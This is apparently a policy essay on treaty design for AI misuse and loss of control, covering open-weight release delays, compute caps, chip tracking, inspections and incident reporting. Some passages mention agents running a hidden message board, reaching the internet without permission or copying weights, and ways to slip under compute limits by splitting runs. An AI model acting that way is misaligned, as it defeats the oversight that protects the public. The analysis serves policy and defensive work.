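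The ministry's stated aims go well beyond this modest effect. The spokesperson said that non-state groups could use AI-generated malicious code against critical infrastructure. The controls, the spokesperson said, would prevent abuse and keep AI under human control while supporting open-source development. The ministry also called the revision routine and said it was aimed at no particular country. Commentators in Global Times instead stressed that China should stop others from "cherry-picking" its most advanced technology. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes earlier talks between regulators and companies about how to keep Western buyers from acquiring that technology and the country's star start-ups.

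All of these aims may be sincere, but the draft serves the commercial ones better. It doesn't cover access through a service, which is how the 2025 attacker used a closed American model, and it lets weights through after only a filing. Its strictest license would apply when a company installs a restricted model on someone else's servers abroad, where the customer is at least known.

The draft matters more for how the government could use it later. If the catalogue takes effect, a Chinese developer of a listed technology will need permission to publish, and Beijing could require a test first without passing a new law. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that in September the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, where they could also discuss the test results.

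It is uncertain whether Beijing would want to. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would prompt a crackdown, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to organize online in China. Damage to Chinese interests from AI-assisted hacking seems to Webster a more plausible trigger, though open models had evidently not led to a crackdown in this way by August.

### Duties on hosting sites, cloud companies and DNA makers

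Hosting sites could refuse any large model whose hash is not on a public list of tested models. This would be simple for original releases, but users constantly upload modified copies, and every modification produces a new hash. A site would have to work out which model each copy came from. Without a minimum model size, the rule would also leave sites with too many harmless hobby projects to check.

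Cloud companies can do more after publication, because the largest open models need data-center chips. Webster estimates that the hardware to run the most capable ones at full capacity costs millions of dollars. A cloud company usually can't see the output of a customer's model, and asking it to look would compromise the privacy of many innocent businesses. But it can verify who is renting, keep the records for a year or two, and quickly cut off a customer when a victim traces an attack to the company's servers. A treaty inspector could test the identity checks by trying to rent a server with false documents.

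These checks do nothing about a gang that owns its chips. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, says chip export controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, which is enough to run even a very large model.

Biological weapons provide another opportunity to intervene, because a weapon-maker has to turn advice into a physical thing. Many would need to order DNA. The company that makes it can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences, check that the buyer is a real laboratory, and report anything suspicious. These checks work equally well whether the buyer got help from an open model, a closed one or a textbook. An inspector can test them by placing disguised orders and seeing which get through.

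The weakness of screening DNA orders is uneven coverage. A buyer rejected by one company can try a less careful one. Laboratories can also now buy benchtop machines that make short pieces of DNA, so the manufacturers of those machines need obligations too. President Biden's 2023 order on AI included screening rules, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A treaty obligation to screen would be harder for a new government to drop, which is a good argument for including one.

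### What criminal law can add

International law already covers much of the harmful conduct. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) obliges every state to outlaw the making of biological weapons by private groups. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) requires its members to punish unauthorized access to computers and to help with each other's investigations. The missing offenses concern earlier steps that can enable the harm, such as publishing a model's weights before a required test or knowingly renting chips to a criminal gang.

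Making it a crime to remove a model's safeguards would be a mistake. Government testers remove them as part of their work, academics do so to study them, and defenders may need to do so to analyze an attack. A prosecutor would have to prove what the person meant to do next, and laws on attempted crimes already deal with that.

Criminal law is a form of what Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance, because it deters people through a credible threat of punishment. It does little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack or who lives in a country that won't extradite. If an attacker used a private copy of a model, investigators would also have no provider's logs and would have to rely on cloud records, payments and traces on the victim's machines. The identity checks on chip rentals and the criminal law therefore depend on each other.

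### Toner's case for using the lag

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner doubts that any system of limits can keep dangerous AI away from malicious people for long. The argument starts from the observation that training the best model costs more each year, while matching any given level of performance costs less. Bernardi and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-3 as an early example. Its computing cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company offered to match the model for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained a total of 56 models with more compute than GPT-3.

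A policy can target whichever models are most capable at the time, or any model with a fixed capability. Misuse is a problem of the second kind, because a model that can help a novice engineer smallpox doesn't become safe when a better model appears. A government would have to restrict it indefinitely, even as more and more people became able to build or run it.

Toner compares this with an imaginary world where building a nuclear bomb takes less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The system would become more intrusive and less effective.

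Toner directs this criticism at a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to track advanced chips, secure the weights of models that could be misused, and build in safeguards. Toner does not object to any of these measures as part of a wider strategy, but rejects the aim of keeping such models out of circulation forever.

The alternative is to treat the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Toner offers a nonexpert's sketch of these preparations, which includes a large program to help infrastructure operators improve their cybersecurity, plans for recovering from a major attack, DNA screening, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines that work against many pathogens. Later open releases or earlier forecasts of dangerous abilities would lengthen the buffer, and Toner supports both.

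Release limits can therefore be worth having even if they only delay access and don't stop every copy, as long as defenders use the time. Toner admits that the buffer might be too short if AI advances very fast, or if a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The argument also doesn't extend to loss of control, because societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than people.

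### What defenders can finish in four to seven months

Toner wrote of a lag of months or years. For hacking, the lag is now about four to seven months, which is long enough for some defenses but far too short for others.

Software makers can do the most. In that time, a company with paid engineers can search its own code with the best closed models, fix what it finds and send out updates, most of which phones and browsers install automatically. A bank can give its administrators physical security keys, which a deceptive email cannot steal. A hospital can make backups that an intruder can't reach and rehearse a day without computers. Bernardi and colleagues would class the hospital's preparations as remedy. They are worth doing early because they help against any attack, including one nobody predicted.

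Getting everyone to install a fix takes much longer than writing it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for the Windows flaw that the WannaCry worm exploited two months later. The worm still disrupted hospitals across England because many machines lacked the update. AI has since sped up attackers' work, as the experiment with GLM-5.3 and Firefox showed.

Power and water companies are in a worse position. They keep control equipment for decades, sometimes after the manufacturer has stopped supporting it, and can replace it only when they have the money and can shut part of the plant down. If a utility begins a two-year replacement on the day a closed model first shows a new hacking ability, then at the current lag it will face open models with the same ability for 17 to 20 months before the work is done. A three-month delay in publishing weights would reduce that only to 14 to 17 months.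 A software company that needs six months to search and repair its code, however, could finish before the weights come out if they were delayed by the same three months.

Medical defenses are also slow. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorization in December 2020. Governments can stockpile masks in less time if factories have spare capacity, but they can't develop a universal flu vaccine in seven months, or even in several times that long.

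Forecasting gives governments more time than any plausible delay would. In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that its Deep Research tool was close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Toner took this to mean that the buffer for that ability had already begun. By December 2026 governments had had about 22 months since then, three times the longest estimate of the hacking lag. That is long enough to pass a DNA screening law and build up stockpiles, though a finance ministry can ignore a forecast more easily than an attack.

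An agreement that relies on adaptation should therefore contain commitments with deadlines. An inspector can verify that all of a state's DNA companies screen their orders by a certain month, that its hospitals have tested their backups, or that its software makers fix serious flaws within a set number of days, but not that the state has "strengthened resilience". Slow work, such as replacing control equipment, has to start before any model has the ability it protects against, so the decision to start must be based on a forecast.

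### The case against limiting release

Even a short delay has costs, and people who defend open models have several good arguments.

One objection to delaying the release of model weights is that outsiders need them for safety research. Outsiders can question a closed model through its service, but they usually can't examine its internal workings, retrain it or repeat another team's experiment on exactly the same version. Bernardi and colleagues list outside scrutiny among the benefits of openness. Supporters of delay reply that most of this work can use models a few months old, and that vetted researchers could study new ones in a secure facility. That is fair, but it matters who does the vetting. Anthropic did not use its veto over METR's review, but a less friendly company might have. An agreement that delays release should therefore let a public body choose the researchers.

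Release limits also leave power with whoever holds the best models. Bernardi and colleagues note that open weights spread decision-making more widely and weaken the largest companies' hold on the market. Webster observes that American companies keep even their older models closed, while Chinese companies appear to share their best. At the present pace of AI progress, limiting the delay to a few months addresses much of this concern, because everybody still gets strong models. It would address less of it if progress sped up a great deal, because three months of exclusive use would be worth much more.

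Governments outside the United States and China are likely to object most to depending on foreign suppliers. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, days after their release. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) says the order followed a report from Amazon that researchers could get around Mythos 5's guardrails. Washington had lifted the controls by July 9, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). But a foreign hospital or ministry that relied on either model would have suddenly lost access through no fault of its own, whereas it could have kept using a model it had already downloaded.

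A government that thinks its security is at stake may break a promise not to cut off other members' civilian users, and the June order suggests how quickly that can happen. An agreement would guarantee access more reliably if it let members keep a tested open model on their own servers, even one some months behind the best. This is another reason to prefer delays to bans.

Finally, a ban may push people to use the models secretly. Copies would circulate on file-sharing networks, where users would have no developer to report faults to and no way of knowing who had tampered with the files. Law-abiding defenders would give up models that criminals kept using. A ban on possessing GLM-5.2 would have hurt Hugging Face during the July break-in.

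This argument is persuasive for models that people already have, but less so for new ones, because training is much harder to hide than a file. Even a fairly cheap model like Kimi K2.5 takes hundreds of chips running for months, and a company that wants investors and customers can't operate in secret. An agreement can place its duties on the companies that train new models, and not on people who hold older weights.

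## Choosing obligations against loss of control

Delaying a release does not prevent an agent from causing harm during training or testing. Obligations against loss of control therefore have to start earlier, with the chips and the training run, and cover models that a company never releases.

The most detailed treaty text of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit best known for warning that AI smarter than people could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles to stop anyone from building "artificial superintelligence", which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt could last for decades. They concede that governments are not yet willing to sign, but the draft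 is useful because it specifies numbers that others can check.

### The training limits

The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer needs permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and can train freely below 10²². A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which is any training after the main first phase. All further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training.

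To get permission for a training run, a developer submits its training code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list. The agreement's technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if it sees worrying abilities. It can also allow larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology.

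Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit compute. They set the threshold for the ban slightly below the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, to allow for better training methods. DeepSeek's R1, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 would have been illegal under this ban.

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token:

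6 × 10¹⁰ parameters × 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens = 9 × 10²³ FLOP

This training run would use 90 times the compute at which monitoring starts and 10% less than the banned level, so the company could go ahead if both inspectors agreed. A thousand chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, would finish it in about ten days. Training on 17 trillion tokens would bring the total to 1.02 × 10²⁴ FLOP and make the run illegal. A later round of post-training that used 2 × 10²³ FLOP would also be illegal, because post-training has a separate limit of half that amount.

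The cap would also reduce misuse, since developers of open models could not train stronger ones either. It would not affect the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people already have.

### Finding the chips and checking their use

Enforcing a training cap requires knowing where the chips are. Under the draft, any linked group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s must be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. States have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They must then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners keep their chips, though some small clusters might have to move into larger data centers, where the owners would use them remotely.

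The limit on undeclared chips is low so that cheating would be slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. But the post-training limit has a weak point. Sixteen H100s, which nobody has to declare, could reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days and five times that in a year.

Small clusters are also hard to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. They would therefore also track new chips from the factory onward. This is feasible because Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. China's growing chip industry is a partial exception.

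Inspectors then have to check what the declared chips are doing. The draft allows for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning some of the declared work to see whether the results match. It helps that training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so a data center with slow cables could still serve customers but could not carry out a large training run. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the operator has to switch them off.

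A state can also ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site. The host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in and faces at most 20 such visits a year. But every member of the governing council has to approve each visit, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the better rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the MIRI draft models these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, and the inspected state has no vote. The draft partly makes up for the veto with national intelligence gathering and with protection and asylum for whistleblowers.

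These chip rules would make some misuse harder. The largest open models need about three eight-chip H100 servers to run, and the draft lists three such servers in one building as an example of a cluster that states must declare, so a criminal gang could not legally keep them on its own premises. But smaller open models could run on hardware below the limit, and inspectors looking for forbidden training would have no reason to read customers' requests to a permitted model.

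### Better algorithms under the same cap

A fixed cap on compute allows more capable models as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The table shows how this would affect a cap that started in late 2025 if the trend continued.

| Date | Compute that 2025 methods would need to match a run at the cap | Comparison | Chips that do the work of 16 in 2025 |
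|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 10²⁴ FLOP | Below DeepSeek V3 | 16 |
| Late 2026 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Near DeepSeek V3 | 5 |
| Late 2027 | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Above Kimi K2.5 | 2 |
| Late 2029 | 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Above GPT-5 | Less than 1 |
| Late 2031 | 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Above Grok 4 | Less than 1 |

Progress might slow under a cap, because testing new methods takes a great deal of compute. But it can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

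The draft's remedy is to restrict research. Its technical body would ban or monitor work on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is possible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

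Governments would find this part of the draft very hard to accept. In the United States it would raise free-speech objections, and courts have never settled whether the government may treat even privately produced nuclear knowledge as secret. Tracking researchers will also reveal less as AI does more of the research.

The draft also provides for a milder obligation, which is to test models trained under the cap and lower the cap when they become too capable. The head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Without limits on research, though, the cap would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters.

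Limits on research would also help against misuse, because slower progress in algorithms would keep dangerous models expensive for small groups. But the limits would also hurt defenders who rely on cheap models.

### Computation after training

DeepSeek used roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP to turn V3 into R1, six times what the MIRI draft would allow for post-training. But the draft limits each run separately and has no rule for adding successive runs together, so DeepSeek could have divided the work into seven runs, each under the limit. Inspectors would still have seen those runs and could have refused them. If DeepSeek had divided the work into slightly more than sixty runs, each would have fallen below 10²² FLOP and needed no permission. A treaty should therefore count all the compute ever used to make a model, including the compute used to make any earlier model it was built from.

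A developer can also get more from a finished model by letting it compute for longer or by running many copies, and the draft limits neither. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrate on training and that controls on running models would be more invasive. They could accept this gap in August 2025 because the models of the time did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. The case for accepting it is weaker now. Inspectors who look only for forbidden training would also miss thousands of unsupervised agents, because from outside the agents resemble an ordinary service.

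An agreement could cover this gap with a limit on running capacity. A company would declare how many chips it uses for agents that act without a person's approval, and would need permission to use more than a certain number. That number is hard to choose, because a thousand agents sharing servers need between 64 and 472 chips, and a limit that low would catch many harmless businesses. It may be better to require declarations at a low number of chips and permission only at a much higher one. Neither requirement would do much about misuse, since a criminal gang needs so few chips.

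### Models that already exist

Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The draft lets people keep running these models and restricts only large modifications, and little else is possible for open models.

An agreement can require more of developers of closed models, starting with security. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that frontier developers protect their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders, test those defenses regularly, and share the details with a government agency on request. A treaty could set a common minimum standard and let testers check compliance by attempting break-ins. This would reduce the risks of both misuse and loss of control as long as the weights stay closed.

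The United States introduced a different kind of rule about weights in January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) put an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and it formally removed the control in November 2026.

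### Reaching rented chips across borders

The rule that removed the control on weights also added one on rented computing power. The United States already restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the purpose is to close this loophole.

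The rule regulates the chips, which stay under American export law wherever they go. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies are based, or have an ultimate parent based, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule counts linked data centers together and also applies if a data center takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

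The American threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. The MIRI draft counts an H100 as 15,840 units, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 758 of them would reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 15 days. A Chinese company could therefore stay just within the American threshold and still train another Kimi K2.5 in 89 days, using almost six times the compute MIRI's cap allows. A thousand agents sharing 64 chips would also be well below the threshold.

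A treaty could use the same mechanism as the American rule, but with a lower threshold and a test other than the customer's nationality, because the danger of losing control depends on what the chips are doing. Each member could require its cloud companies to report every large customer, whatever its nationality, along with the customer's ultimate owner and the general type of work. This would add only a little protection against misuse beyond identity checks on people who rent chips.

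Stan (2026), in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, reports that exceptions to the American rule still let Chinese companies use computing power abroad for recommending content and rent capacity inside the United States. Renting inside the United States at least keeps the work where American authorities can investigate it. According to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), the rule's effect will depend largely on enforcement by the Commerce Department, which had resisted introducing it. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls. Beijing might object less to a reporting duty that also applied to American companies, though it would still be giving up information about its own companies.

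### Use inside the laboratory

A company can obey every limit on training and still lose control of a model in its own data center. It therefore needs to report what it uses its models for internally, how many agents are running, what those agents can access and who is watching them, and outsiders need to be able to check these reports.

American companies have proposed some of this for domestic law. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Kimi K2.5 would fall below the compute threshold, though the MIRI draft would have banned it. The Decoder reports that companies would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator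 with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic also proposes that a government agency review, at least once a year, which developers the law covers.

If the 15-day deadline ran from June 27, when OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged its agents' message board, a report would have been due on July 12, four days before Hugging Face announced the attack. If it ran from the first sighting a month earlier, the report would have been due around mid-June. But the company could have decided that a message board was not a serious incident. A treaty should therefore list the events that require a report, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, creating its own credentials or copying weights. It should also require companies to search their records, since Anthropic took seven months to discover its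 January break-in.

Some reporting already crosses borders. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI disclosed the July break-in to the European Commission's AI Office, and mentions assessments that American state laws may be poorly suited to such cases.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further. Its outline for US law includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. It also includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

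The wait addresses internal use more directly than the other parts do, because it gives people time to find a fault before the model passes it on to a successor. Sixty days would have just covered the eight weeks or so that OpenAI took to go public. Even 90 days would have been far too short for Anthropic's January break-in. The wait is useful only if somebody uses it to look for faults, so outside evaluators should have access to the records during that time. A law would also have to define "much stronger", or companies could avoid the wait by improving their models in small steps.

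### The charge of regulatory capture

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry shaping the rules for its own benefit. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) had raised a related worry in September about an earlier Amodei essay. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

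The charge has some merit, because making every company wait equally long between models tends to preserve the current ranking, which benefits whoever is ahead. The details of such plans can also favor the companies that write them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that a proposal from OpenAI was far more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure danger, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessments.

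But the leader also gives up the most by waiting, and Amodei is not the only one calling for limits. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a cool reception outside Anthropic, yet VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pleaded for strict limits on the same day as Anthropic. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary. This support also comes from within the industry, so it does not settle the matter. The charge is a good reason to let a public body set the thresholds and choose the evaluators. It is not a reason to drop outside testing, which METR's doubts about Anthropic's own risk report suggest is needed.

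### Which duties a treaty could contain

Some parts of these plans only make sense inside one country, such as whether federal law should override state law. Most of the others could be written into a treaty.

| Obligation | Possible treaty duty | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on internal use | Each state collects them and shares a summary | Little, except against insiders |
| Outside evaluators | Each state licenses its own and uses shared tests | Considerable, if they also test hacking and biology |
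| Security for weights | A common minimum standard | Considerable against theft, none once weights are public |
| Limits on running capacity | Declaration of large fleets of agents | Little |
| Incident reports | Notice to other members within days | Some, because the warning also helps defenders |
| A wait before building the next model | The same wait for all members | None, if customers can use the model in the meantime |
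| Power to halt | Each state must have it and must answer requests to use it | Considerable before release, none afterward |

The wait is a strong candidate for a treaty because a country that adopts it alone loses time to its rivals. If the United States is about seven months ahead of China, three 90-day waits would use up the lead, assuming Chinese developers lost no time themselves. The wait is also among the hardest duties to verify. Inspectors would have to know when a model was finished and confirm that nobody was using it for research, which would require access to a company's most sensitive logs.

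A power to halt matters because companies don't always stop on their own. OpenAI's staff saw the warning in June and didn't stop. The MIRI draft lets its technical body pause the training runs it monitors. If a state or company keeps breaking the rules, members can impose sanctions, sabotage the project by hacking or, as a last resort, use military force. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let an international official switch off one of its data centers. It would be more realistic to require each state to have the legal power to halt training and internal use, and to explain itself within days if it refuses another member's request to halt.

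### How the limits should end

States will hesitate to accept a cap if they cannot see how it ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares conditions for raising or removing a cap. Finke's first criterion is that a condition should track the real level of risk, and the second is that it should leave states enough control over their own affairs. Ease of verification and success in earlier treaties rank below these.

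No available condition does well on all four. An expiry date is easy to verify but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and developers could spend the last year preparing to race. An expert panel might judge the risk more accurately, but governments could disagree with it about which risks matter. Progress in safety research would be the most accurate measure if people could agree on how to define it.

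Another option is to relax the cap after a period without AI incidents. Finke warns that safety under a cap is weak evidence of safety without one, and that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose. The condition is especially poor for loss of control, because a falling total might only mean that misuse had declined. One database that Finke cites counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. This condition would also give companies a reason to hide incidents that they are supposed to report under a treaty.

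Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This arrangement favors states that want the cap to end, because they only have to withhold agreement. The MIRI draft has unlimited duration, so its restrictions continue until the governing council agrees to change them. A treaty could also keep reporting and security duties in force permanently, since they burden states much less than a cap does, while the cap came up for renewal.

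Members may also want to leave early. Finke would allow this in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. That figure comes from a scenario in which a state outside the agreement acquires enough chips to train a model at the cap and begins building a data center for them. A member that wants to stay ahead must be able to leave before the data center is finished. The fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, although the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale will take twelve. In a study of 86 international agreements, roughly seven in ten notice periods were longer than four months. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, required three months, and the Paris Agreement on climate requires a year.

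Under the MIRI draft, withdrawal takes twelve months, during which the departing state has to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. Finke wants the withdrawal period to let a member respond to a rival outside the agreement, while Scher and colleagues want it to protect everyone else from the member that leaves.

Finke's four-month notice period also depends on a training cap so high that reaching it takes an entire frontier data center. A rival could reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP with only about 116 chips running for 100 days, and could install them in weeks. By Finke's reasoning, the notice period would have to be much shorter under that cap, leaving the remaining members almost no time to react. One compromise would free a departing state from the training cap after four months but keep inspectors in its data centers for the full twelve months.

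## Deciding which states must join for each risk

A member that withdraws becomes a non-party, like every state that never signed. The damage non-parties do depends on the task. Some shared tasks fail if a single country stays out, others progress if most large countries take part, and a few need only one country to act.

### Barrett's three kinds of problem

The economist Scott Barrett organized his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) around this distinction. It is about global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helped provide them. Each government is tempted to let others do the work, and no world government can make it contribute. The strength of that temptation depends on how the countries' efforts combine.

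Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* gives an example of each kind. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, a single best effort would be enough, and one country would have every reason to make that effort alone. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977, and the disease would still exist if nobody had isolated the patient and vaccinated their contacts. Slowing climate change depends on total effort, because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from.

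Suppose nine countries make an effort of 10 and a tenth country does nothing. The asteroid project gets the largest effort, 10. The climate project gets the sum, 90. The smallpox project gets the smallest effort, zero. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, describes the three kinds of goods as a spectrum, from those that one country can supply to those that need every country.

In his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett also asks whether the last country left to act would want to do so. With smallpox it would, because eliminating its own cases would let it stop paying for vaccination for good. A problem like that needs coordination and some money, but little punishment.

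Unlike the last country with smallpox, the last country still publishing model weights would have an incentive to hold out. If developers everywhere else stopped publishing, its own developers would get all the users of new open models and the investors those users attract. All countries might be better off if none published, but each would gain most by publishing while the others did not, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement on releasing weights therefore needs rewards or penalties that smallpox eradication mostly did not need.

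### Where each stage belongs

The same classification works for the stages at which an AI agreement can act.

| Task | Kind of problem | States that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing dangerous training runs | Weakest link | The few with strong developers or large clusters |
| Keeping control of agents inside laboratories | Weakest link | The same few |
| Preventing publication or theft of weights | Weakest link | The same few, and any state where developers store weights |
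| Reducing fraud and hacking with published weights | Total effort | Nearly all |
| Preventing the release of an engineered pathogen | Weakest link | All |
| Finding a software fix, a vaccine or a safer training method | Single best effort | One, if it shares the result |

In the first three rows, loss of control and misuse are both weakest-link problems among a small and largely identical group of states. They differ once a model's weights are published, because a criminal can then run them almost anywhere, and stopping that use takes nearly every government. An agent that escaped and rented its own servers would create the same difficulty, since it too could look for the country with the most careless cloud companies.

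Hacking belongs under total effort because each country that catches its own criminals removes some of the attacks. A contagious pathogen differs because one release anywhere threatens everyone. Barrett classes defense against bioterrorism as a weakest-link problem and predicts that governments will spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. Each government gets only a fraction of the worldwide benefit of its own prevention, and none can count on the others to stop an attack. If Barrett is right, governments will tend to prefer adaptation over limits on release, even where limits would do more good.

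The last row is more hopeful. Americans developed the polio vaccines for the United States, and the world then used them. A method for keeping agents under control could spread the same way if the company that found it were willing to publish it. Anomaly cautions that even goods one country could supply alone tend to be undersupplied, because leaders prefer that another country pay.

### How the number of actors changes the odds

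Suppose each of *n* actors independently has a chance *p* of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 10,000 people would use a downloaded model for a major attack, each with a 0.01% chance of succeeding in a year, and three frontier developers each have a 10% yearly chance of losing control of an agent. These figures only illustrate the formula, since nobody has measured either chance.

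Misuse: 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Loss of control: 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

The next table assumes for the moment that an agreement removes all risk from the people and companies it binds.

| Share left outside | Potential attackers | Yearly chance of an attack | Developers | Yearly chance of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 63% | 3 | 27% |
| A third | 3,333 | 28% | 1 | 10% |
| A tenth | 1,000 | 9.5% | – | – |
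| A hundredth | 100 | 1% | – | – |

To bring each chance below 5% a year, the agreement would have to reach about 95% of the attackers but all three developers. Reaching the developers is much easier, even though it allows no exceptions, because they answer to at most three governments. If the attackers were spread evenly over 190 countries, reaching 95% of them would take about 180 governments.

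Leaving one developer out of an agreement is tolerable only for a short time. If that developer has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI each year, the chance that it does so at least once in ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

Membership doesn't remove all the risk, either. If good obligations cut a member's yearly chance of losing control from 10% to 3%, three members would still have a combined chance of 9%. Two members and one outsider would have a combined chance of 15%. Bringing in the outsider would reduce the risk more than any further improvement in the two members' own safety, which could not lower the total below the outsider's 10%.

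### One publisher supplies everyone

The formula also assumes that the actors are independent, which is false for misuse. All 10,000 attackers depend on somebody publishing a model, and a single publication supplies every one of them. The calculation must therefore estimate first the chance that somebody publishes, and then the chance of an attack if they do.

Suppose three states each have a developer with a 50% chance of publishing a dangerous model this year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Multiplying that by the 63% chance of an attack after publication gives a 55% chance of an attack this year. For simplicity, this assumes every publication happens at the start of the year.

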